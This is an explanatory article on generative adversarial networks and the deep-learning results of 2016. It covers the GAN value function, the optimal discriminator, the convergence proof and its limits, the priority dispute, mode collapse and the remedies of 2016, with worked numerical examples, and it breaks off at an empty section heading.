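# Generative adversarial networks and the deep-learning results of 2016: how they worked and what they implied for AI safety and forecasting

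## What deep learning could and could not do before 2016

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that produces new data, most often images, resembling a set of examples. It consists of two neural networks that compete with each other. The generator turns random noise into a sample, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the method in 2014. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2016) counted GANs among the three most popular approaches to generative modelling, the branch of machine learning that builds models to produce data like the examples they learn from.

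In 2016, a Go program beat a champion, a new speech synthesiser sounded much more natural than earlier ones, and Google's translations improved greatly. People who followed AI discussed these results together, as signs of how fast the field was moving and of what might go wrong with it. All of them used deep learning, which had been conspicuously successful for about four years but still had some equally conspicuous gaps.

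### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes the simplest kind as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), each of which takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Each function is a layer, and each number it returns is a unit. The last layer gives the output, and the layers before it are the hidden layers. The number of layers is the network's depth, which is what "deep" refers to in "deep learning".

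Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own set of numbers, called weights, then adds up the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function. Without some non-linearity, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. By 2015 the most popular non-linear function was the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compared them to knobs and estimated that a typical system might have hundreds of millions.

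Training sets the network's weights automatically. It needs a loss function, a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and a procedure for reducing the loss. That procedure, gradient descent, calculates whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, Goodfellow described gradient descent as finding the bottom of a valley by always stepping in the steepest downhill direction (Conn, 2017, *Transcript*). He traced the idea to Augustin Cauchy in the 1840s, if not earlier.

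As a toy example, suppose a network predicts the rent of a flat, in hundreds of dollars, from its number of rooms. It has one hidden unit with weight w₁ = 2 and one output unit with weight w₂ = 3. For a one-room flat, the hidden unit gives 2 × 1 = 2 and the output unit gives 3 × 2 = 6. The true rent is 10. If the loss is half the squared error, it is ½ × (6 − 10)² = 8.

The calculation works backwards from the output. The loss changes at a rate of 6 − 10 = −4 per unit of output. The output is w₂ times 2, so the rate for w₂ is −4 × 2 = −8. The hidden unit affects the loss only through w₂, so its rate is −4 × 3 = −12, and because the input is 1, the rate for w₁ is also −12. Both rates are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Raising each weight by a hundredth of the size of its rate, to w₂ = 3.08 and w₁ = 2.12, increases the prediction to about 6.53 and reduces the loss from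 8 to about 6.0.

The backward calculation, called backpropagation, is "nothing more than a practical application of the chain rule", as LeCun and colleagues put it. But it gives the rate for every weight in one backward sweep, and no one could train a network with millions of weights without something like it. In practice, engineers run the loop on a few examples at a time, which is called stochastic gradient descent. They then measure the trained network's performance on a test set of examples kept out of training.

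None of this was new in 2016, or in 2012. Several groups discovered backpropagation independently in the 1970s and 1980s. But by the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks, partly because they expected gradient descent to get stuck in poor local minima, where no small change to the network reduces its error even though much better solutions exist. For large networks that fear turned out to be mostly wrong. Goodfellow also blamed slow computers. People could run only a few experiments, and if those failed they concluded that neural networks were brittle. Opinion began to turn in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and collaborators trained a three-layer network without the special structural restrictions that earlier deep networks had needed. Goodfellow thought this changed expectations more than it changed the technology. By the time he spoke to Conn, researchers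 often trained networks over a thousand layers deep, and they no longer used the 2006 techniques.

### The ImageNet result of 2012

A contest in labelling photographs settled the matter. ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million images, which crowd workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly competition on a subset of about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, with the same training data and hidden test set for every entrant. A program could give five labels per image, and the judges counted an error only if none was correct.

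In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet challenge. In this kind of neural network for images, each unit takes input from a small patch, and units at different positions share the same weights, so the network can detect a pattern it has learned anywhere in the image. Kunihiko Fukushima had devised the basic design around 1980, and Yann LeCun had later combined it with backpropagation. The Toronto network had 60 million parameters. The table gives the winning error for each year. The last two rows come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the rest from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

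| Year | Winner | Error (five guesses allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC team, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox team, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Toronto team, convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, convolutional network | 3.57% |

The Toronto team made a little over a third fewer errors than the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, which had an error rate of 26.2%. A version the team trained on extra data reached 15.3%, or about two fifths fewer errors. Goodfellow was therefore exaggerating when he told Conn that the team "got half the error rate of the second place team". LeCun and colleagues, who included Hinton, a member of the winning team, wrote "almost halving". Even so, a gap of ten percentage points was enormous in a contest where the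 previous year's winner had improved on the year before by 2.4 points, and in 2013 the vast majority of entrants used convolutional networks.

The design of Krizhevsky's network was some thirty years old. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their lecture for the 2018 Turing Award, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton credit the network's success mostly to the million or so labelled images that Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators had collected and to Krizhevsky's efficient use of graphics processors, which do many calculations at once. The network had a few novelties, including rectified linear units and dropout, which randomly switches units off during training so that the network does not merely memorise its examples. Otherwise, they say, it was "basically just" the kind of network that LeCun had been developing for years. Anyone forecasting the field from its ideas alone would have missed the jump, because the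 ideas had been in print for decades and enough data and computing power had only just become available.

Supervised deep learning needed a lot of labelled data, and ImageNet's labels came from people. Goodfellow had worked at Google on a system that read street numbers with human accuracy after training on more than 10 million labelled images. He pointed out that a child gets the idea of a digit from a few examples in kindergarten.

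### Labelling and generating

A network that labels photographs reduces a large input to a small output. A colour picture 256 pixels on a side holds 196,608 numbers, and the ImageNet answer is one of 1,000 names, which carries at most about 10 bits of information. Most of the picture does not matter to the answer, and a good classifier learns to ignore it. LeCun and colleagues describe the later layers as amplifying whatever separates the classes and suppressing the rest, such as pose, lighting and background.

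A model that generates pictures has to supply all the detail that a classifier can discard. In Goodfellow's example, a program can write the word "car" without specifying the paint, the reflections or the road, but to produce a picture of a car it has to specify all of them consistently. He noted that several groups had programs that captioned photographs by 2014, while programs that generated photographs from sentences only started to work properly in 2016.

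Generating images is hard partly because the output is large, and partly because many different outputs can be correct. A photograph of a dog has roughly one right label, but countless images would satisfy a request for a photograph of a dog, and the ordinary way of training a network handles that badly. Suppose a model has to predict one pixel in the next frame of a video, and the pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), depending on which way a head turns. Under squared error, a guess of black or white has a loss of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.5. A guess of mid-grey (0.5) has a loss of 0.25 every time, so grey has the lowest average loss even though it is never correct. The average of the possible outcomes always minimises expected squared error, so a model trained this way tends to blend many possible sharp pictures into a blurred one.

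Goodfellow illustrated this in his tutorial with 2015 work by Lotter and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the next frame in an animation of a turning head. With squared error as the loss, the eyes were smeared and the ears nearly disappeared. When the researchers added a GAN loss, the predicted frame was sharp. The same problem arises when a program enlarges a small photograph, because many detailed pictures shrink to the same small one, and a network that averages over them produces a blurry image.

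A generative model must learn a probability distribution over pictures, from which it can draw one specific picture at a time. In the tutorial's notation, the training examples come from an unknown distribution p_data, and the model represents an estimate of it, p_model. One standard method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the training examples as probable as possible under p_model. Since the probabilities must sum to one, raising them around real pictures lowers them elsewhere. Researchers using this method have to design a formula for p_model that is rich enough to describe photographs but simple enough to compute, and the attempts before 2016 gave up some richness or some ease of computation. GANs do not require an explicit formula for p_model.

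In December 2016, no generative model could train on ImageNet and produce images as convincing as the photographs in it. Goodfellow's tutorial included a figure showing what an ideal model would produce, and he had to use more real photographs from the dataset as the output. A network had won the contest for labelling ImageNet photographs more than four years earlier. Video was even harder to generate. In a lecture given after the 2018 award, Bengio and colleagues still described representing all the plausible continuations of a clip as "essentially an unsolved problem".

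### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program, usually called an agent, observes a situation, takes an action and from time to time receives a number, the reward. Nobody gives it the right answer. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action for each situation, to increase its total reward. Games suit this method because the score or the final result can serve as the reward, and the program can play as often as the computer allows. It can also play against copies of itself, which is called self-play. Arthur Samuel used self-play for a checkers program as early as 1959.

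The reward carries little information, however. A program that loses a game of two hundred moves gets one number at the end, which doesn't identify the bad move. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a reward contains a few bits of information, about as little as a label. They say that a system that learns from rewards alone therefore needs a very large number of attempts, and often ends up brittle outside the narrow task it practised. In May 2015 LeCun and colleagues judged combinations of deep learning and reinforcement learning to be "in their infancy", though they were impressed by a system that had learned to play many different video games. They also observed that supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, had overshadowed learning from unlabelled data, which they expected to matter far more in the long run. Just before 2016, then, deep learning was very good at reproducing human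 labels, promising at video games and poor at making pictures.

### The results of 2016

Conn and the two guests, Goodfellow and Richard Mallah, gave the dates below for the year's results in the January 2017 interview. The dates also include the tutorial's, which they did not give.

- March: AlphaGo, a program by the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go.
- June: DeepMind published a paper on one-shot learning, in which a system picks up a new category from a single example.
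- November: Google's neural translation system made headlines.
- December: OpenAI released Universe, software that lets one agent play many different computer games.
- December: Goodfellow gave his tutorial on GANs at the NIPS conference.
- During the year: DeepMind produced WaveNet, which generates speech one audio sample at a time.
- During the year: researchers at Google Brain used reinforcement learning to design neural networks.
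- During the year: two groups fooled image-recognition systems with physical objects, one with printed pictures and the other with a pair of oddly coloured glasses.

Goodfellow told Conn that the exciting results from 2012 to 2015 were all cases of AI copying a human ability. People labelled the images, and a network learned to reproduce the labels. He said the breakthroughs of 2016 "were all about exceeding human performance". His main example was AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves of expert players and then improved on them by self-play.

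This claim still needs testing, and the ImageNet table already casts doubt on its dates. *Introduction to Computer Vision* puts a trained person's error on that task at about 5%, which ResNet beat in 2015. Like every winner before it, ResNet had learned from human labels. A system that only copies people can evidently outscore them on a given test, so a better-than-human score cannot be what set AlphaGo apart. The difference may be that AlphaGo's improvement came from practice and no longer from human examples.

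By that standard, much of the list falls on the copying side of Goodfellow's distinction, as he partly acknowledged. He estimated that Google's translation system had closed a little more than half of the gap between older systems' scores and human scores. He also said that the generative models chemists had begun to use for drug discovery produced more molecules like the known ones, when everyone wanted better ones. A GAN trained on photographs also copies. It plays a game against an opponent, as AlphaGo did, but the game rewards it for imitating the photographs.

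## How a generative adversarial network works

GANs began as a way to avoid checking too many image statistics. In May 2014, some of Goodfellow's fellow students at the University of Montreal wanted a network to produce photographs by matching such statistics. Their program would check that a batch of generated images had the right average brightness, then that every pair of pixels had the right correlation, then every triplet. Pairs don't capture enough of what makes a photograph look real, and even a thousand-pixel image has about 166 million triplets, far too many to check. Goodfellow suggested that a second network could learn a thousand or so features worth checking, as he told Bauman (2025) in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*. The others objected that training one network was hard enough without training another inside the same loop. He went home, adapted some code from an earlier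 paper, and had a network producing handwritten digits that night.

The second network, the discriminator, replaces a loss function that a person would otherwise have to write. Squared error favours a grey guess for a pixel that is always either black or white when the generator can't predict which. A discriminator trained on real frames learns that grey never occurs there, so it penalises the generator more for grey than for black or white.

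### One round of training

Let G(z) be the image that the generator makes from a list z of random numbers, and D(x) the probability of being real that the discriminator assigns to an image x. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained the two networks in alternation. Each round went like this:

1. Draw a batch of noise lists and run each one through the generator to get a batch of fakes.
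2. Draw a batch of the same size from the real examples.
3. Run the discriminator on both batches and adjust its weights a little, so that D rises on the real images and falls on the fakes.
4. Draw a new batch of noise and run it through the generator, then run the results through the discriminator.
5. Adjust the generator's weights a little, so that D rises on the fakes. Leave the discriminator's weights alone.

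The program can repeat steps 1 to 3 several times before it goes on. Goodfellow and colleagues did them once per round, because that took the least computation. By late 2016 Goodfellow thought that updating both networks at the same time, one step each, worked best in practice.

Step 3 is ordinary supervised learning, except that nobody has to label the images, because each label is simply whether the image came from the dataset or the generator.

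Step 5 is unusual because backpropagation runs through both networks, first the discriminator and then the generator. It can do so since the discriminator's output, D, depends on the fake's pixels, which depend on the generator's weights. Along the way, it computes whether slightly increasing each pixel's value would raise or lower D. Goodfellow called this "a strange kind of reinforcement learning". Like a reinforcement-learning agent, the generator produces something and gets a score, but with information about how to improve it. The scoring also changes during training because the discriminator keeps learning.

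The 2014 paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Unlike police, however, the discriminator provides a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the image more convincing. Goodfellow later remarked that one could just as well think of the discriminator as a teacher. The generator never receives real photographs, so it learns about the data only through the discriminator.

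### The value function

A single formula scores both networks:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, the first over real images x drawn from the data distribution p_data and the second over random noise z. The logarithms are natural.

The first term measures how well the discriminator recognises real images. If D(x) is 0.99 for a real photograph, the photograph contributes about −0.01. At 0.5 it contributes −0.69, and at 0.01 it contributes −4.6, so a confident mistake lowers the score much more than an uncertain answer does. The second term does the same for fakes, where the correct output is 0. Neither term can exceed zero. A discriminator that was always certain and always right would score 0 in total, and one that always returned 0.5 would score 2 × log ½, or about −1.386.

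Training the discriminator raises V, and training the generator lowers it. The generator can affect only the second term, since G doesn't appear in the first. Game theorists call this a minimax game because the generator is trained to minimize the maximum V that the discriminator can reach. It is also zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

### The best possible discriminator

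Suppose that the generator stays fixed for a moment, and write p_g for the distribution of its outputs. Suppose also that D can take any value at all for each image, independently of its value for other images. Then V splits into a separate small problem for every image x. If a is the probability of x under p_data and b is its probability under p_g, the discriminator has to choose the number y between 0 and 1 that maximises

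a log y + b log(1 − y).

The slope of this expression is a/y − b/(1 − y). Setting it to zero gives a(1 − y) = by, and so y = a/(a + b). The best discriminator is therefore

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

If the discriminator receives equal numbers of real and fake images, D*(x) is the fraction of appearances of x that are real.

Suppose there are only two possible pictures, a cat and a dog. Real pictures are cats 80% of the time, and the generator produces each animal half the time. Among 100 real pictures and 100 fakes, there will be about 80 real cats and 50 fake ones, so the best estimate of the probability that a given cat is real is 80/130, or about 0.615. For a dog it is 20/70, or about 0.286. The discriminator cannot distinguish a real cat from a fake one, because they are the same picture. It can only detect that the generator makes too few cats and too many dogs, and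 the higher estimate for cats pushes the generator to produce more of them.

D* also gives the ratio of p_data to p_g at every point, as D*/(1 − D*). GANs estimate this ratio by supervised learning, and Goodfellow regards this approximation as what sets them apart from other generative models.

### What the generator minimises

Against the best discriminator, the generator faces the score

C(G) = E[log(p_data / (p_data + p_g))] + E[log(p_g / (p_data + p_g))],

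where the first average is over real images and the second over fakes. To see what this measures, let m be the half-and-half mixture of the two distributions, (p_data + p_g)/2. The denominator in both fractions is 2m. Each logarithm therefore contributes a constant −log 2, and the two constants add up to −log 4. What remains is a sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

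KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. The average of KL(p_data‖m) and KL(p_g‖m) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD, which is also zero only when the two distributions match. It never exceeds log 2, the value it takes when they have no outcomes in common. So

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_data, p_g).

The generator's lowest possible score is −log 4, about −1.386, which it reaches only if p_g equals p_data. D* is then ½ everywhere, and the discriminator does no better than random guessing.

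In the cat and dog world, the mixture m is 65% cats and 35% dogs. The two divergences from it are about 0.054 for the data and 0.047 for the generator, which makes the JSD about 0.051. Twice that is 0.101, so the score should be −1.386 + 0.101 = −1.285. Putting the discriminator's values straight into V gives the same answer:

0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 + 0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714 ≈ −1.285.

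If the generator moves to 60% cats and the discriminator adjusts, the score falls to −1.338. At 70% it is −1.373, and at 80% it reaches −1.386.

For a while, many researchers thought that this result also explained why GANs made sharp pictures. Maximum likelihood amounts to minimising KL(p_data‖p_model), which becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to something that occurs in the data. A model too simple to fit all the data will therefore spread its probability too widely and produce in-between images that resemble nothing real. The Jensen–Shannon divergence penalises such omissions less. Goodfellow had believed this explanation too, but dropped it after researchers trained GANs to minimise other divergences, including KL(p_data‖p_model), and still got sharp pictures. By the end of 2016 he thought the reason for the sharpness was "not entirely clear".

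### The loss that people used in practice

The generator's side of the formula has a practical problem. Early in training, the fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The original loss then gives the generator almost no gradient, at the stage when it most needs a strong one.

The discriminator's last layer computes an unrestricted number, the logit, and converts it into a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). A logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of about −4.6 gives 0.01. The generator's original loss is log(1 − D), and its derivative with respect to the logit is −D. For a fake with D = 0.01, this gradient has size 0.01. Backpropagation multiplies the generator's gradients by this small number, so the generator's weights hardly move.

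Goodfellow and colleagues suggested a different loss for the generator, −log D. Its rate of change with respect to the logit is −(1 − D), which has size 0.99 for the same fake. Both losses push the logit upwards, but the new one pushes hardest on fakes that the discriminator confidently rejects, where the original pushes least.

| D for the fake | Gradient size, original loss | Gradient size, replacement |
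|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The original loss gives the generator the largest gradients for fakes that already pass for real, while the replacement gives the largest gradients for fakes that the discriminator rejects. The replacement became known as the non-saturating loss because its gradient does not shrink toward zero when the discriminator confidently rejects the generator's fakes.

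According to the 2014 paper, replacing the original loss does not change the game's fixed point. But the game is no longer zero-sum, so a single value function cannot describe it. The Jensen–Shannon result holds for the original loss, which Goodfellow said did not perform especially well. The only argument for the replacement was that it kept the gradients strong.

### The convergence proof and its conditions

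The ideal generator copies the data, but training may not find it. The 2014 paper also contains a proof that training converges, but the proof depends on very favorable conditions. Both networks must have enough capacity, which in the proof means that G can produce any distribution and D can take any value at any point. The discriminator must reach its optimum before each update of the generator. Each update must also change the distribution p_g directly, in sufficiently small steps, as if one could simply raise the probability of a cat from 0.50 to 0.51.

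For any fixed discriminator, V is a linear function of p_g. The generator tries to minimize the maximum of V over all discriminators, and the maximum of a set of linear functions is always convex, or bowl-shaped. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, and the earlier theorem shows that the only global minimum here is at p_data. In the cat and dog world, the falling scores follow one side of this bowl, so a generator taking small steps downhill will end up at 80% cats.

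Real training meets none of these conditions. A network of fixed size can produce only some distributions. The proof also requires a fully optimised discriminator, but in practice the discriminator gets one small step per round. According to the 2014 paper, optimising it fully would take far too much computation and would lead to overfitting on a finite dataset.

The most serious violation is that gradient descent adjusts the generator's weights rather than p_g itself, and the score, though convex in p_g, is not convex in the weights. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. If the score were convex in the weights, a network halfway between the original and the swapped version could not be worse than either. It generally is worse, because averaging makes the two units identical, so the network effectively loses one of them.

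In the reviews that NIPS published of *Generative Adversarial Nets*, one referee recommended acceptance but wrote of the paper's proof that "basically this result says nothing about realistic situations". Another asked whether it was enough for each update to improve the score, since the improvements might shrink so fast that training stalled short of the optimum. Goodfellow and his co-authors answered the second point with standard conditions on step size. On the first, they agreed that the proof was about functions and not weights. They said it was meant to show that the criterion was sensible, and that statisticians accept the same kind of proof for other methods whose optimisation can also get stuck.

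The theorem shows that if training succeeds completely, it produces the right distribution. It gives no reason to expect training to succeed, and the paper's only evidence for that was experimental. In the first version, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues conceded that using a network introduces "multiple critical points", places where the gradient vanishes. In the conference version of *Generative Adversarial Nets*, they wrote more bluntly that "the proofs do not apply". Two years later, Goodfellow knew of no theoretical argument that GAN training should converge, and none that it shouldn't. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of optimisation methods, still observes that the usual conditions for global convergence fail when both players are neural networks.

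The generator can go wrong when the discriminator lags behind. In the cat and dog world, if the discriminator stays fixed at 0.615 for cats and 0.286 for dogs, the generator does best by producing only cats, because a cat always scores higher. The generator can be brought back to 80% cats only if the discriminator keeps adjusting. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this problem in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario". Researchers now call it mode collapse.

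Goodfellow and colleagues also saw a weakness in the discriminator. Researchers had recently found adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees no change but a classifier confidently mislabels them. A network can evidently assign an image to a class with high confidence even when the image has none of the features a person would look for. Goodfellow's group took this as a sign that GAN training might be inefficient, presumably because a generator could raise its score without making a better picture.

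### Other ways to build a generative model

Little theory supported GAN training, so the case for GANs was that they avoided the drawbacks every rival method accepted in order to have a formula for p_model.

| Method | Probability it gives an image | Drawing one sample takes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | Exact | One step per value | Slow sampling |
| Variational autoencoder | A lower bound | One pass | The bound may be loose |
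| Boltzmann machine | Known up to a constant | A long chain of random changes | The constant |
| Noise-contrastive estimation | Known up to a constant | Depends on the model | The noise becomes too easy to detect |
| GAN | None | One pass | Balancing a game |

An autoregressive model breaks an image into its individual values and predicts each one from all those before it. WaveNet does the same for audio. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the exact probability of the whole image, so the model can be trained directly by maximum likelihood. But it must also generate the values one at a time, which takes 196,608 steps for a colour picture 256 pixels on a side, while a GAN produces them all at once.

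A variational autoencoder has a generator much like a GAN's, but its second network takes a real image and estimates which noise values could have produced it. This makes it possible to compute a lower bound on the image's log-probability, and training raises that bound. If the second network's estimates are too crude, the gap between the bound and the true log-probability can leave the model with the wrong distribution even after perfect training on unlimited data. Variational autoencoders had a reputation for producing blurrier images than GANs. Goodfellow, who had introduced GANs and so was not a neutral judge, called this "a subjective opinion" because nobody had a good way to measure image quality.

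A Boltzmann machine gives every possible image a score, then divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get a probability. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, that sum has 2⁷⁸⁴ terms, a number with 237 digits. Researchers therefore relied on estimates from Markov chains, which change an image at random, a little at a time, until it counts as a fair sample from the model. There is no clear test of when the chain has run long enough. Boltzmann machines had helped to revive deep learning in 2006, but by 2016 people rarely used them. Goodfellow told Bauman that getting recognisable digits out of a Boltzmann machine took a lot of struggle, and that his first GAN produced them in two minutes. He also said he had been very lucky, because the settings he copied from an earlier project worked the first time.

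Noise-contrastive estimation is the method most closely related to a GAN. It also trains a model to tell data from fakes, and it uses the same value function. However, its fakes come from a fixed source of noise with a known formula, and its discriminator is the expression p_model/(p_model + p_noise) rather than a separate network. This expression has the same form as D*, and training adjusts p_model inside it. Once the model is roughly right about even a few of the variables, telling data from noise becomes easy and learning slows dramatically. A GAN avoids this by letting the source of fakes improve. The intended product of noise-contrastive estimation is the model inside the discriminator, whereas a GAN is trained to produce the generator.

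GANs also had drawbacks. They give no probability for an image, so researchers couldn't directly check the probability a trained model assigned to a set of held-out photographs. They also can't directly produce data made of separate units, such as words. The generator learns from small changes to its output, and while a pixel can become slightly brighter, there is no small step from "cat" to another word. When one of the 2014 referees suggested trying the method on sentences, Goodfellow and his coauthors replied that it would need an extension. Goodfellow still listed this as an open problem in 2016, with three possible solutions. Variational autoencoders have the opposite restriction and cannot use separate units in the noise. Autoregressive models can produce words, and later large language models generate text this way, one piece at a time.

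His friends' original objection has also held up rather well. Goodfellow told Bauman that GANs are no longer the leading method largely because of the burden of training a second network inside the loop.

### Who had the idea first

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had worked on pairs of networks with opposed objectives since 1990, long before GANs were introduced in 2014. In the early 1990s he published a method called predictability minimisation (PM), in which one network turns data into a code of several numbers and another tries to predict each number from the rest. The first network trains to make those predictions fail, which pushes the numbers towards statistical independence. A GAN does the reverse, turning independent random numbers into data. An anonymous NIPS reviewer pointed this out and asked whether the new method should perhaps be called "inverse PM".

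Goodfellow and colleagues replied in the published version of their paper. They argued that a GAN is trained entirely through competition, whereas predictability minimisation adds competition to some other task. They pointed out that the networks in predictability minimisation compete over a single number, while a GAN's generator produces a whole image for its opponent to examine. They also claimed that, of the two methods, only GANs are a true minimax game.

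Schmidhuber (2019) disputed the minimax claim, arguing that one network in predictability minimisation maximises the same function that the other minimises. He seems to be right. The 2014 paper itself describes one network in the older method as making two outputs similar and the other as making them different, which sounds like a minimax game. The reversed direction is a more substantial difference, because predictability minimisation turns pictures into codes, and that does not by itself generate pictures.

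Schmidhuber's larger claim is that a GAN is a special case of his 1990 work on what he calls artificial curiosity. In that work, one network produces outputs and another learns to predict their effects, and one minimises what the other maximises. He argues that the result is a GAN if the "effect" of an output is 1 when it belongs to a given set and 0 when it does not. The two systems are similar, but this description leaves out at least one part of a GAN. The discriminator also trains on genuine examples, which the generator did not produce, and without them it would have nothing to compare the fakes with.

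It would be fair to credit Schmidhuber with the general principle, and the Montreal group with turning it into a method that generated images and analyzing the method's optimum. On that reading, the principle was 24 years old when it was first used to generate images of digits and faces.

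## Why adversarial training is unstable

Most neural networks are trained to minimise a single loss, and a small enough step down its gradient lowers it. A GAN has two losses, one for each network, and a step that lowers one usually raises the other. Training should end at a Nash equilibrium, where neither network could lower its own loss by changing only its own weights. At the end of 2016, Goodfellow considered the failure to reach this equilibrium the largest problem facing GANs.

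Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) that they knew of no feasible algorithm for finding a GAN's Nash equilibrium, although algorithms existed for special cases. Researchers therefore ran gradient descent on both losses at once, which can fail even when each player has only one number to adjust.

### A game with two numbers

Suppose one player controls x and minimises xy, while the other controls y and minimises −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The gradient of xy with respect to x is y, and the gradient of −xy with respect to y is −x, so with simultaneous steps of size 0.1 the updates are

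new x = x − 0.1y
new y = y + 0.1x.

From (1, 1) the first move reaches (0.9, 1.1), and the second reaches (0.79, 1.19). The squared distance from the solution goes from 2 to 2.02 to 2.0402. It grows by 1% at every step, because the cross terms cancel when one adds up the squares:

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01 × (x² + y²).

With steps of 0.1, the two numbers circle the solution about once every 63 steps, and each lap ends about 37% further out. Steps of 0.01 reduce the drift to about 3% a lap. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the path is a perfect circle, so the players never get closer to the solution. If both players were minimising x² + y² instead, steps of 0.1 would cut the distance by a fifth with each step.

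Updating x and y in turn helps a little. If y responds to the new x, the first round reaches (0.9, 1.09), and the path becomes a closed loop instead of a spiral, but it still doesn't reach the solution. Goodfellow reported that real GANs often seemed to do something similar, moving from one kind of sample to another without settling.

### How a generator collapses

Mode collapse is the most common harmful form of this wandering. A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as one common kind of picture. In the cat and dog example, a generator facing a fixed discriminator did best by producing only cats. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proved more generally that an unrestricted generator facing a fixed, continuous discriminator does best by turning every noise input into an image that the discriminator rates as most likely to be real. Several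 earlier papers had asserted this without proof.

Salimans and colleagues described how a generator comes to produce identical images. The discriminator processes each image separately, so its gradients contain no information about whether the fakes resemble one another. If it rates one kind of image highest, the gradients for many similar fakes point towards that image, and the fakes converge on it. The discriminator then learns that this image is fake, but because the fakes are now identical, they receive identical gradients and move together to the next highly rated image. Luke Metz and colleagues showed this in 2016 with data made of several separate clusters of points. Their generator produced one cluster at a time and kept cycling between them.

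Goodfellow explained collapse by the order in which the two networks are optimized. If the discriminator is fully optimized against each version of the generator, the generator does best by matching the data distribution. If the generator is instead optimized against a fixed discriminator, it can do as well as possible by producing a single image, the one the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Simultaneous gradient descent doesn't clearly favour either order, but it often behaves like the second. Complete collapse was rare, but partial collapse was common. A generator might make many images with the same colours, or several views of the same dog.

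### The remedies of 2016

Feature matching, one of the techniques that Salimans and colleagues introduced, changes the generator's loss. The generator no longer maximises the discriminator's rating. It minimises the squared difference between the average features of real images and of fakes,

‖E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]‖²,

where f is the output of one of the discriminator's hidden layers. Suppose f has a single feature, which is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. Real pictures average 0.8. A generator that makes only cats has a loss of 0.2² = 0.04, and one that makes 80% cats has a loss of zero, so producing only cats is no longer the best choice. This is close to the original Montreal plan of matching image statistics, with a network choosing the statistics. Its weakness is that very different collections of images can have the same averages.

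Minibatch discrimination lets the discriminator use information about how similar each image is to the rest of its batch. For each image, an extra layer computes several lists of numbers from the hidden features and measures how far each list is from the corresponding list for every other image. It converts each distance d into a closeness e^(−d), which is 1 for identical lists and about 0.05 for a distance of 3. For each list, it adds up these values. In a batch of 64 identical fakes, each image gets a total of 63 from the others, while varied photographs get far less. The discriminator still classifies one image at a time, but it can now penalise an image for having too many near-copies. Salimans and colleagues found that this gave better-looking images than feature matching, but that feature matching worked much better for training classifiers with few labels. Goodfellow advised people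 to copy the published code, since small changes to the features made the results much worse.

Metz and colleagues' unrolled GANs compute the generator's gradient by simulating several future updates of the discriminator and backpropagating through all of them, so the generator's update accounts for the discriminator's likely response. In the cat and dog example, if the generator switched to cats alone, the best discriminator would lower its estimate for cats from 0.615 to 0.8/1.8, or about 0.444, and raise its estimate for dogs to 1. Training against that response rewards the generator for continuing to produce dogs. Fully optimising the discriminator takes tens of thousands of steps, but Metz and colleagues found that simulating ten or fewer noticeably reduced the loss of modes. By the end of 2016, nobody had scaled the method up to ImageNet.

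All three remedies came from experiment and intuition. Salimans and colleagues acknowledged that they had no guarantee of reaching the point where the generator matches the data.

### When real and generated images barely overlap

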